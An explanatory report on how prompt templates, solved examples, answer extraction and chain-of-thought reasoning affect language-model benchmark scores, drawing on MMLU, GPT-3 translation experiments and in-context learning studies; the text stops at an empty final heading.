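# Building Prompt-Based Elicitation into Language-Model Benchmarks and Applications

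## What does a benchmark score depend on besides the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers, researchers and buyers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A benchmark result usually appears as one percentage beside a model's name, but that percentage also depends on what instructions the testers wrote, whether they showed the model solved examples, how long a reply they allowed, and how their software extracted the answer from the reply.

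The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples and the question. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show an ability it already has. In this report, it doesn't involve changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

MMLU is a convenient example because its questions are short enough to follow from start to finish, though tests of this kind no longer separate the strongest models. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Vals AI stopped adding new models to its leaderboard for *MMLU Pro*, a harder successor, because scores had saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 led that leaderboard with 92.38% in September 2026.

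### One question, from template to score

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It sends the prompts, keeps or drops the history of the exchange, offers tools and reads the answers. In *Inspect*, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, an evaluation consists of a dataset of questions with their correct answers, a "solver" that gets an answer out of the model, and a "scorer" that grades that answer. The solver may be a single call to the model or an agent that runs commands on a sealed-off computer over many turns.

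Inspect Evals' *MMLU* is a ready-made version of the test for this harness. One question is which of Centaurus, Cygnus, Cassiopeia and Cepheus is the bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky. The dataset contains the question, the options and the correct letter, C. The harness inserts the question into a prompt template. *The Prompt Report*, a survey by Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), defines a template as a function with blanks that produces a prompt when they are filled. Here the template adds an instruction to reply with only the word "ANSWER", a colon and one letter.

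That prompt is zero-shot, meaning it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt contains a small number of them. The original MMLU prompt began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved questions from a fixed set, the new question, and "Answer:". Hendrycks and colleagues tested both forms on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them. Random guessing would score 25%.

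A template can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the zero-shot template is the question followed by "Answer:", and the chain-of-thought template replaces "Answer:" with "Let's think step by step." A third template puts solved examples before the question, each with its reasoning written out and its final answer after four hash signs, which software can search for.

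The harness has to turn the model's output into a letter. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counted the most likely letter as its answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) still uses this method, limiting the output to one token. The method always yields a valid letter, but many of the models that Inspect supports do not provide these probabilities. Inspect Evals therefore reads the written text instead and marks anything in the wrong form as an error, which lowers scores slightly.

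Scoring a written reply requires an extractor, a rule that finds the answer in the text, often using a regular expression (a search pattern). Schulhoff and colleagues note that extractors usually take the first label they find, but the last may be better when the model has written out its reasoning. For example, a reply that considers Cygnus, rejects it and settles on Cassiopeia contains the letters for both options. If the extractor returns C, the question is scored 1, otherwise 0, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

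Inspect Evals tested three models from late 2025 on 200 questions with each of its two prompts, and the results show how much a score can misrepresent a model's knowledge.

| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored far below chance. It worked through each problem in its reply instead of giving only a letter, and the scorer marked every such reply wrong. Its runs also timed out after a little over 100 questions. This harness cuts replies off at 16 tokens unless the tester turns on chain of thought, which left little room for working through a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.5 points from the change of prompt. The standard error on each score is about 3.5 points, so the gain is too large to be chance, but the two prompts differ in layout as well as in examples, so the examples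 may not account for all of it.

This matters for comparisons mainly because not everyone has used the same prompt and extractor, so two scores reported under the same benchmark's name may come from different tests. Mai and Liang (2024), who run tests at Stanford, wrote in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that developers frequently produced their published MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways.

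### Models that continue text and models that answer requests

How much a prompt has to accomplish depends on the kind of model. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, so it continues text and has had no training in answering requests. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though it were continuing a list on a web page.

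An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to do what a request asks. OpenAI's early one, InstructGPT, replied to the same request with a sentence about people going to the Moon and taking pictures. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that such training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. A reasoning model has had another kind of training and produces a long chain of thought without being asked.

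With a base model, the tester has to write a text whose most natural continuation is the right answer. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026), a study of 95 models, ended the prompt for base models with "the correct answer is:" and the prompt for instruction-tuned models with "what is the correct answer?" The study also turned every answer option into a plain statement and checked which statement each model assigned the highest probability, without including the question or option letters. Instruction tuning barely changed accuracy on the statements but considerably improved it on the prompted questions. As a result, prompted accuracy overtook statement accuracy at smaller model sizes for tuned models than for base models. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that prompted accuracy mixes support for the right answer with the ability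 to express it in the requested format. That seems right, but statement ranking doesn't purely measure knowledge either, since it depends on wording, and choosing among options shown together may be an easier task.

Solved examples are the usual way to improve a base model's score. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples with written-out reasoning raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, by 20 to 54 points over zero-shot, in trials of 50 questions per source. This closed much of the gap with the instruction-tuned version, but the base model still seldom laid out its reasoning in the numbered steps the experiment needed.

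*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by Yandex's Alice AI Team, compares base models on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With one solved example in the prompt, Yandex's model scored 50.5%, and Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3-Super each scored 50.4%. With no example (zero-shot), they scored 60.4%, 51.9% and 34.7% respectively. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, scored 38.1% with the example and close to zero in every zero-shot setting the team tried. The team also used more randomness in generating the zero-shot answers, so the missing example is not the only difference. Still, the one-example scores alone would have made the first three models look equal.

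Instruction-tuned models instead have difficulty with prompts in a form unlike the one they trained on, so Inspect Evals recommends the zero-shot prompt for them and the five-example prompt for base models. Giving both kinds the same prompt introduces its own bias. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) deliberately used one sentence-completion prompt for every model, acknowledged that this could put the tuned ones at a disadvantage, and retested 21 of them with questions instead.

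The bias can determine whether a base model or its instruction-tuned version looks better. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found tuned models ahead on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the prompt contained worked reasoning. Without examples, the tuned versions of LLaMA3-70B and Kimi-K2 fell behind their base versions, with drops of 32.7% and 31.2%, though the base models also used a special method for selecting their output. By contrast, on *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave a model named V3 40.5% and its base version 2.7%. The prompts and output limits also differed between the two, so training may not account for the whole 37.8-point gap.

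Reasoning models need less prompting to reason, but they need enough room in the output limit to finish. *The LALA Benchmark* reports that missing output lowered the score of a Mistral reasoning model, and Gemini 3 Pro's zeros on MMLU look like a more extreme case of the same problem. For these models, much of the set-up has moved from the prompt's wording to the length limits and the reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

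### Writing the score down

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, give a notation that keeps the model and the prompt apart. Slightly simplified, it is

S(M, P) = (1/n) × Σ J(yᵢ, M(P(xᵢ)))

where the sum runs over the n questions of the benchmark. Read it from the inside out. The template P turns question xᵢ into a full prompt, the model M produces a reply, and the scoring rule J compares that reply with the correct answer yᵢ. For the constellation question, J is 1 if the extractor finds C and 0 if it does not. The formula assumes that everything else stays fixed: the extractor, the length limit, the tools, the randomness. Where those vary too, P has to stand for the whole set-up.

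A benchmark normally reports S at one prompt, which may be called P₀. The elicitation gap is what the model loses by that choice:

gap(M) = max S(M, P) − S(M, P₀)

with the maximum taken over all allowed prompts. "Allowed" matters here, since a prompt with the answer key pasted into it would score 100% and measure nothing but copying.

Nobody observes that maximum. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of a hundred tokens, and testers try between a few and a few hundred. They may find a prompt that does much better, as in a 2021 experiment in which a change of prompt improved GPT-3's translations, but they cannot rule out a better one. Automatic search does not remove this uncertainty. When Sadjoli and colleagues used programs to search for better prompts, the optimised prompt scored lower than the original for some models on some tasks. For one model on MMLU, the search for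 better instructions and examples produced nothing new.

The best prompt found so far can score no higher than the maximum any prompt could achieve, so every measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.5 points on MMLU, so its gap at the zero-shot prompt was at least about that large. GPT-5.1's score stayed at 84%, which is consistent with either no gap or a large one that neither prompt exposed.

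The bound applies only to exact scores on a fixed set of questions. If someone tries fifty prompts on the same hundred questions and keeps the one that scores highest, its high score will be partly luck, and some of the gain will disappear on new questions. The usual protection is a held-out test set, which contains questions that were not used to choose the prompt.

### Three things a designer may want to measure

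Whether a large gap is a fault in a benchmark depends on what the designer wanted to know. Elicitation should reach the level relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the model's upper limit, according to *Best Practice* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The document builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

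A benchmark can usefully measure how models respond to an ordinary request. The designer writes a plain prompt of the sort a user might type, gives it to every model and reports S(M, P₀). If a model does badly on a plain question, that counts as a finding about the model. Sadjoli and colleagues call this approach "model-centric" because it requires a model to handle whatever prompt it gets.

A benchmark can also measure the best performance a model can achieve, the maximum of S. A prompt that happens to suit one model and not another then distorts the result, so the designer has reason to adapt the prompt to each model. In 2026, people argued about how far to take such adaptation in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

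If the designer instead cares about one particular product, with its own template, length limit and tools, the prompt to test is the one the product will use. The international network treats this as a matter of external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real conditions.

These aims can rank two models differently. Suppose models A and B take a test of 100 questions about invoices. A is fairly good at giving the right figure immediately. B makes more mistakes that way, but is excellent when it writes out the calculation first. The product is a bookkeeping app that shows replies in a small box and cuts them off after 20 tokens.

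| | Plain question | Best prompt found | Inside the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 80 | 68 |
| Model B | 55 | 90 | 52 |

The firm that makes the app should choose A. A researcher who wants to know how well current models can handle invoices should report B's 90 and add that the true maximum may be higher. On the plain question, A's elicitation gap is at least 10 points and B's is at least 35, so a leaderboard that printed only the first column would understate B's ability much more than A's. The firm would still choose the right model from that leaderboard, but only because its app leaves as little room for working as B uses when asked the plain question. If the firm raised the limit to 500 tokens and adopted B's best prompt, B might well outperform A in the app too.

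## Where did the proposal to build prompt programming into benchmarks come from?

Reporting a score by the number of solved examples in the prompt became common with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a model for each benchmark, changing its weights by training it further on thousands of labelled examples of the task. Brown, Mann and colleagues left the weights unchanged and put everything the model needed into the prompt.

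Brown and colleagues ran most tests zero-shot (with no solved examples), one-shot (with one) and few-shot (with as many as the model's 2,048-token limit allowed, usually between 10 and 100). They considered zero-shot the most convenient form but sometimes "unfairly hard", even for people. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for instance, may not know which columns to include, and one example would show them.

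Scores mostly rose with the number of examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another question set, it scored 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5%. The few-shot average over 42 benchmarks also grew faster with model size than the zero-shot average. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models were better at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the prompt without changing the weights.

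Brown and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had seen in training, although the paper's title calls language models learners. They added that the answer might differ from task to task. They thought GPT-3 probably learned to unscramble words from the examples, but that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining".

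One of their results already looked like recognition. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, but an ordinary passage gives no sign that the answer should be one word. So Brown and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank layout with solved examples, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% without examples to 86.4%. With only one example it was 72.5%, perhaps, they suggested, because the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. The examples probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer the test required rather than improving its understanding of stories.

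Other people had already pointed out that a bad prompt can hide what a model knows. Jiang (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised accuracy on a test of factual knowledge from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better prompts, and argued that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. Arram Sabeti, who had early access to GPT-3, wrote in arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020) that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. He had GPT-3 write stories under the same title and invented author, but changed the line above them. The story was more polished when that line introduced it as an award-winning short story, and had more spelling mistakes when the line introduced it as a story from fanfiction.net.

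In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021), Reynolds and McDonell used these observations to explain few-shot scores and make proposals for benchmarks. They argued that examples mainly help GPT-3 locate a task it learned during pretraining, which they called "task location", and often do not teach it the task. If so, a well-written prompt with no examples should do about as well as one with examples.

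### The French-to-English test

Translation suited the argument because nobody learns French from 64 pairs of sentences, which, as Brown and colleagues note, fill a page or two at most.

Reynolds and McDonell measured translations in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's output matches a human reference translation. It counts how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference. In its usual form,

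BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. B is a penalty for output that is too short. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, with r the length of the reference and c the length of the output. A good translation in different words loses points, so even human translators score well below 100. If a model answers a French sentence with more French, almost nothing matches.

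The experiment used Babbage and the larger Curie, two models that OpenAI offered through its paid interface. Reynolds and McDonell first reran the prompts from the GPT-3 paper. Then they tried a "simple colon" prompt, which puts the word "French", a colon and the sentence on one line and "English" with a colon on the next. A third prompt introduced the French phrase and ended with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". The table lists Curie's BLEU scores under those OpenAI had published for the model that Reynolds and McDonell believed Curie to be.

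| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 22.4 | 31.4 | not reported | 38.3 |
| Original, rerun on Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | not run |
| Simple colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | not run |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not run | not run | not run |

The colon prompt with no examples scored 5.4 points higher than the original prompt with ten. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by 0.1 points, but adding only one lowered it by 5.7. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the outputs and concluded that GPT-3 had treated the single example as part of a continuing story, so the example's meaning carried over into the next translation.

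The colon rows are the best evidence in the paper because only the number of examples changes along them. The original prompts also changed in layout, since Brown and colleagues phrased the zero-shot version as a question ("What is the English translation of...") and used a sentence followed by an equals sign when they included examples. For the largest GPT-3, the published French-to-English score rose from 21.2 with no examples to 33.7 with one, and an unknown part of that 12.5-point gain came from dropping the question.

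The experiment has several weaknesses. It covers only one task, which Reynolds and McDonell attributed to limited time and money. They wrote that simple layout changes also improved many of the GPT-3 paper's worst zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but they gave no figures. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored 23.5, below the original prompt's 25.1 with ten examples, and only the masterful translator prompt scored higher, at 26.5. No zero-shot prompt reached the published 64-shot score of 38.3. Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 examples, and their reruns mostly scored well below the published figures, possibly because OpenAI had since changed the models. Examples may therefore still have raised scores by several points.

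Reynolds and McDonell also had to guess how large the models were. They matched Curie to the GPT-3 version with 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, later tested the models on five standard measures and found that Curie's results were close to those of the 6.7-billion version, and Babbage's to those of the 1.3-billion one. A forum post, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes an OpenAI index that also lists Curie at 6.7 billion. If that is right, Curie's 33.3 should be compared with a published zero-shot score of 15.5 and a 64-shot score of 36.4. This helps Reynolds and McDonell, because Curie then falls 3.1 points short of the 64-shot score instead of 5.0.

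### Prompts as programs

Reynolds and McDonell described writing prompts for a base model such as GPT-3 as "programming in natural language." They presented several techniques and advised combining them.

Direct specification signals the task with a word such as "translate", a longer description such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second-grader, or just a layout, as in the colon prompt. None of these explains how to do the task, so they work only if the model can already do it.

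Reynolds and McDonell recommended demonstration, which means including solved examples in the prompt, when the answer needs an unusual format or the task is easier to show than to describe. Because the model processes the whole prompt as one text, they advised adding context to make clear that the examples are separate cases and not a sequence to continue.

A proxy is a character or situation, such as the masterful translator, that implies the behaviour the user wants. A user who wants thorough, simple explanations and frank correction could list those qualities, but GPT-3 might then write a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and is more likely to produce what the user wants.

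A prompt also has to exclude unwanted continuations. GPT-3's output reflects the range of ways anyone might have continued the text, and "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence could easily continue with a second French sentence. A line break after the sentence makes that less likely. Changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence" and putting the sentence in quotation marks help further. Ending the prompt with "English:" is safer still, because hardly anything but English makes sense after it. On this view, many examples work partly because a text that has repeated a pattern thirty times will probably repeat it again, whereas after one example a change is still plausible.

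When a question needs reasoning but the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must do all its work in a single pass through its network. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that this partly explained GPT-3's poor results on some sections of MMLU, whose prompt ended in "Answer:". They proposed delaying the answer with a phrase such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices". The reasoning has to come first because a model that starts with an answer will spend the rest of its reply justifying it.

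Writing such a prompt for every task takes a lot of time, so they proposed metaprompts, general phrases that lead the model to write the task-specific part itself. One was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." When this followed an analogy question from a college entrance test, GPT-3 continued with a sensible four-step procedure for solving analogies. When it followed an algebra problem asking for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x, GPT-3 split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81.

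Other metaprompts were forms in which fixed text alternated with blanks for the model to fill. One told a story about a machine that finds the best expert for any question. When the question was how to align artificial general intelligence, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk as the expert. Reynolds and McDonell offered all of these as illustrations and did not measure how much metaprompts raised scores.

Free reasoning creates a practical difficulty for a benchmark, which is that the harness still needs an answer it can read. Their solution was to break in at the right moment and add the words "Thus, the correct answer is", so that the model's next words would be the verdict. To find the moment, their software calculated, after every token, how likely GPT-3 would have been to write that phrase next. In symbols, it looked for the position

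t* = the t that maximises P(phrase | prompt, tokens 1 to t)

The probability is low in the middle of an argument and rises when the argument is finished. Nobody can be sure that a value is the highest until they see that later ones are lower, so a working version has to generate some extra text and cut back to the highest point, or settle for stopping at a threshold. It also needs access to the model's probabilities.

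### Four proposals for benchmarks

Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when GPT-3 failed at zero-shot translation, it had often done something other than translate, such as writing another French sentence or a row of underscores, as if for a student to fill in. They called these catastrophic failures and recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. A model leaves 250 unattempted and gets 600 right. Its score is 60% overall and 80% on the 750 items it attempted, and the two figures fit together as follows:

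overall score = share attempted × accuracy on attempts = 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

A second model attempts all 1,000 items and also gets 600 right. A leaderboard would show a tie, but a clearer prompt might help the first model a lot and would probably help the second less.

The first model might not score 80% if it attempted everything, because the items it skipped may be harder. If its other answers stayed the same, its score would be between 60% and 85%. A model can also get close to 100% accuracy on attempts by answering only the questions it finds easy, so a benchmark that reports this figure should print the overall score next to it.

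The designer also needs a rule for what counts as an attempt. A row of underscores is easy to classify, but Gemini 3 Pro's zero on MMLU, where the scorer rejected the form of the replies, is harder. In that case the designer needs to count the answers the harness could not read separately, since removing them as "unattempted" would leave nothing to score.

Some benchmarks now do something close to what Reynolds and McDonell wanted. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and reports accuracy both overall and on attempted questions. Most of its unattempted items, though, are questions a model declined to answer rather than tasks it misunderstood. Other tests still combine all outcomes into one score, as Inspect Evals' version of MMLU does.

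The second proposal was metaprompts, which would let a benchmark keep its closed questions and automatic scoring while giving the model room to reason. Reynolds and McDonell warned that a model which writes part of its own prompt can drift from the task, so designers should check each metaprompt on a range of tasks and models. The idea spread quickly in a simpler form, the phrase "Let's think step by step", which now appears in textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Reasoning models have since made such phrases less necessary.

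They argued for using language models as graders because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. They had found that GPT-3 was much better at detecting bizarre passages than at avoiding them in its own writing. Model graders are now routine for open-ended answers, and harnesses such as Inspect include ready-made ones. But a model grader also needs its own prompt. In the notation S(M, P), the scoring rule J becomes a model with its own template, so changing the grader's instructions can change every score on the leaderboard.

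They also wanted text-based games, which could test whether a model keeps track of objects, gathers information, solves problems or deceives other characters. Researchers have built benchmarks from interactive fiction and bluffing games. But many tests of agents now put the model on a sealed-off computer with real files and commands, which is closer to the work people want agents to do.

### Do examples locate a task or teach it?

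Reynolds and McDonell proposed a test of their thesis. They predicted that if the catastrophic failures were removed from the translation results, zero-shot and 64-shot scores would be nearly equal, and one-shot scores would be worse than both. They did not test this because they lacked scores for individual sentences. Later researchers tested the thesis more directly by altering the examples in the prompts.

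If examples only identify the task, it should not matter much whether their answers are right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with two ways of computing each model's answer. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case. Random labels are still right half the time when there are two choices, so they also tried examples in which every label was wrong. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples.

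Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. The examples had mainly shown the models what the inputs looked like, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out. Reynolds and McDonell had made a similar claim based on one translation test, and Min and colleagues extended it to two dozen datasets.

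It does not hold for all larger models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that "positive" always meant negative, and graded the replies against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its normal score, while one that follows them should score far below the 50% expected from guessing. Small models' scores barely changed. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had taken the reversed rule from the prompt and applied it despite what its training suggested about the words.

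In the same experiment, the original GPT-3 models, including the largest, fell only to about the level of guessing. Reynolds and McDonell had based their thesis on these models, which fit it unusually well. Google's PaLM could drop to 31% with reversed labels, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below guessing. When Wei and colleagues used meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", the tuned models did better than the untuned ones. Tuning seems to have made the models better at learning an arbitrary rule but less likely to follow one that contradicts the ordinary meaning of words.

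*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured task recognition and task learning separately on 16 datasets. With random labels, a model can only rely on recognizing the task. With arbitrary symbols as labels and no instructions, it has to learn the rule from the examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model could recognize tasks, beating guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. Recognition hardly improved with larger models or more examples, but learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the true labels. So even GPT-3 could learn a new rule when its training did not conflict with it, which makes "locating" too narrow a description of that model as well.

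Two further studies are consistent with this account. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made results significantly worse in the LLaMA and Falcon families of open models, over 100 runs each. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked recognition and learning during pretraining and found that the two compete, and that models with stronger competition did worse with examples.

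The line between the two abilities is not sharp. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may seem to learn a new rule when it is matching the pattern in the examples to a concept from its training, which would make learning an advanced kind of recognition. Even then, the distinction matters to a benchmark designer, because the score depends on the content of the examples only when the model seems to learn from them.

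Longer prompts have made that content more valuable. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) increased the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000, using a small Llama-2 model with a context window of 80,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets, and by as much as 50.8. Several of these datasets have dozens of labels, such as 77 kinds of bank customer request, so ten examples cannot cover them all. The software allowed only valid labels as output, so the gain cannot come from better formatting.

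Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model mostly looks up similar cases among the examples rather than working out a general rule. As evidence, they found that it did nearly as well when each example could draw only on others close to it in the prompt. They also tried two much larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on a dataset with 151 labels, this time without restricting the output. Accuracy levelled off fairly early, and part of the gain came from fewer invalid labels, so the extra examples helped these models partly by showing them which labels were allowed.

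In translation, where the argument began, examples still seem mostly to help a model locate a task it has already learned. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, found that additional examples improved classification and summarisation but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning. All of this evidence comes from models of 2024 or earlier, so it is a weaker guide to current reasoning models.

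A designer can check which case applies to a benchmark by rerunning the few-shot prompt with the answers in its examples shuffled. If the score holds, the examples are probably serving as instructions, and a clearer zero-shot prompt may replace them. If the score drops, as it might on a test that uses a company's own codes for customer complaints, the examples contain information the model needs, and a zero-shot version would be a different test.

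## How do worked examples and step-by-step reasoning enter a benchmark's rules?

A designer who puts solved examples in a prompt must choose how many to use, where to get them, how to order them and whether to include reasoning. The rules must also specify whether the model answers with a letter or in full, how the harness extracts the answer, how random the output may be and how many attempts the model gets. Different choices have given the same model very different scores.

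*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta's Llama2-13B scored 49.4% in the company's own paper, 59.4% on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 67.6% in Meta's notes on its successor, Llama 3. The leaderboard put it less than a point behind Llama3-8B, while Meta's notes put it 11 points behind. Both evaluations used 25 examples, but the leaderboard compared the probabilities of full answers, while Meta asked the model for a letter.

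### Choosing the examples

Hendrycks and colleagues fixed five solved questions per subject for MMLU, and testers have generally used them. Gu and colleagues think this has made MMLU results more reproducible than those of many other tests. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, the Hugging Face leaderboard used ten examples and Stanford's HELM suite used none.

Each additional example lengthens the prompt for every question. If an example takes 100 tokens, five of them add about 7 million tokens to a run over MMLU's 14,079 test questions, and 25 add about 35 million. Gu and colleagues used five examples in all their tests because earlier analyses suggested that more would seldom make a meaningful difference. Five is reasonable for ordinary multiple-choice questions, but a test with dozens of labels may need hundreds, as in the long-prompt experiments with bank customer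 requests.

The worked examples have to come from outside the scored questions. Gu and colleagues picked theirs by hand from each test's training data, checking their quality and the mix of answers to avoid a prompt whose answers were, say, four As and one B. Choosing at random takes less work but can produce lopsided sets. Software can also find the solved questions most similar to each test question. The prompt then changes with each question, so reproducing the score requires the whole pool of examples and the search method.

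The order of the examples matters too, and in early models it had a very large effect. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four labelled film-review snippets on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. With most of the bad orders, predictions were heavily skewed towards one label, even though the four examples had an even mix of labels.

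An order of examples that works well for one model can work badly for another, so a benchmark designer could not solve the problem by choosing one order for all models. With the same order, the largest GPT-2 model scored 88.7% and the next largest scored 51.6%. Lu and colleagues also ranked the 24 orders by score for two sizes of GPT-3 and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.05).

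The effect is smaller in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, mostly open ones of up to 27 billion parameters, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the same examples produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points in accuracy, and switching to a different set produced one of 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. Two teams that shuffled the same examples independently would typically get scores a little over two points apart for the same model, and leaderboards often rank models on gaps of that size.

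Li and colleagues could find a nearly optimal order for the worked examples by trying up to 128 orders on about 250 labelled questions that were not in the test. But the best order for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did no better than a random order on MATH, a harder set. A benchmark designer can publish one fixed order, which is reproducible but may happen to suit some models, or average scores over several orders, which takes more runs.

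### Adding written-out reasoning

Early in 2022, Google researchers showed that few-shot examples worked much better on mathematics when they included reasoning, which raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then replaced the examples with a single added sentence. The results below are for text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model of that time. MultiArith is another set of arithmetic word problems.

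| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Both | 92.8% | 51.5% |

The sentence beat eight answer-only examples by 45 points on MultiArith, where going from two such examples to eight raised the score only from 33.7% to 33.8%. These results support Reynolds and McDonell, who had proposed such phrases the year before without measuring their effect. But examples with reasoning still beat the sentence on both tests. The sentence also helped only on certain kinds of question. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

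Suzgun and colleagues tested the same idea on a harder collection of tasks later in 2022. Their BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 tasks on which earlier models, answering directly from few-shot prompts, had not beaten the average human rater. When the examples included reasoning, PaLM beat that average on 10 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that the earlier benchmark results had substantially underestimated what language models could do.

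Requiring reasoning on every question would waste a lot of tokens. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reviewed over 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a great deal in mathematics and formal logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, accuracy with and without it was almost identical unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Worked examples that include reasoning mostly helped on the same datasets as a plain instruction to reason. A benchmark designer should therefore leave room for working in a test with calculations, but can probably leave it out of a test of recall with little loss.

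### Letters or full answers

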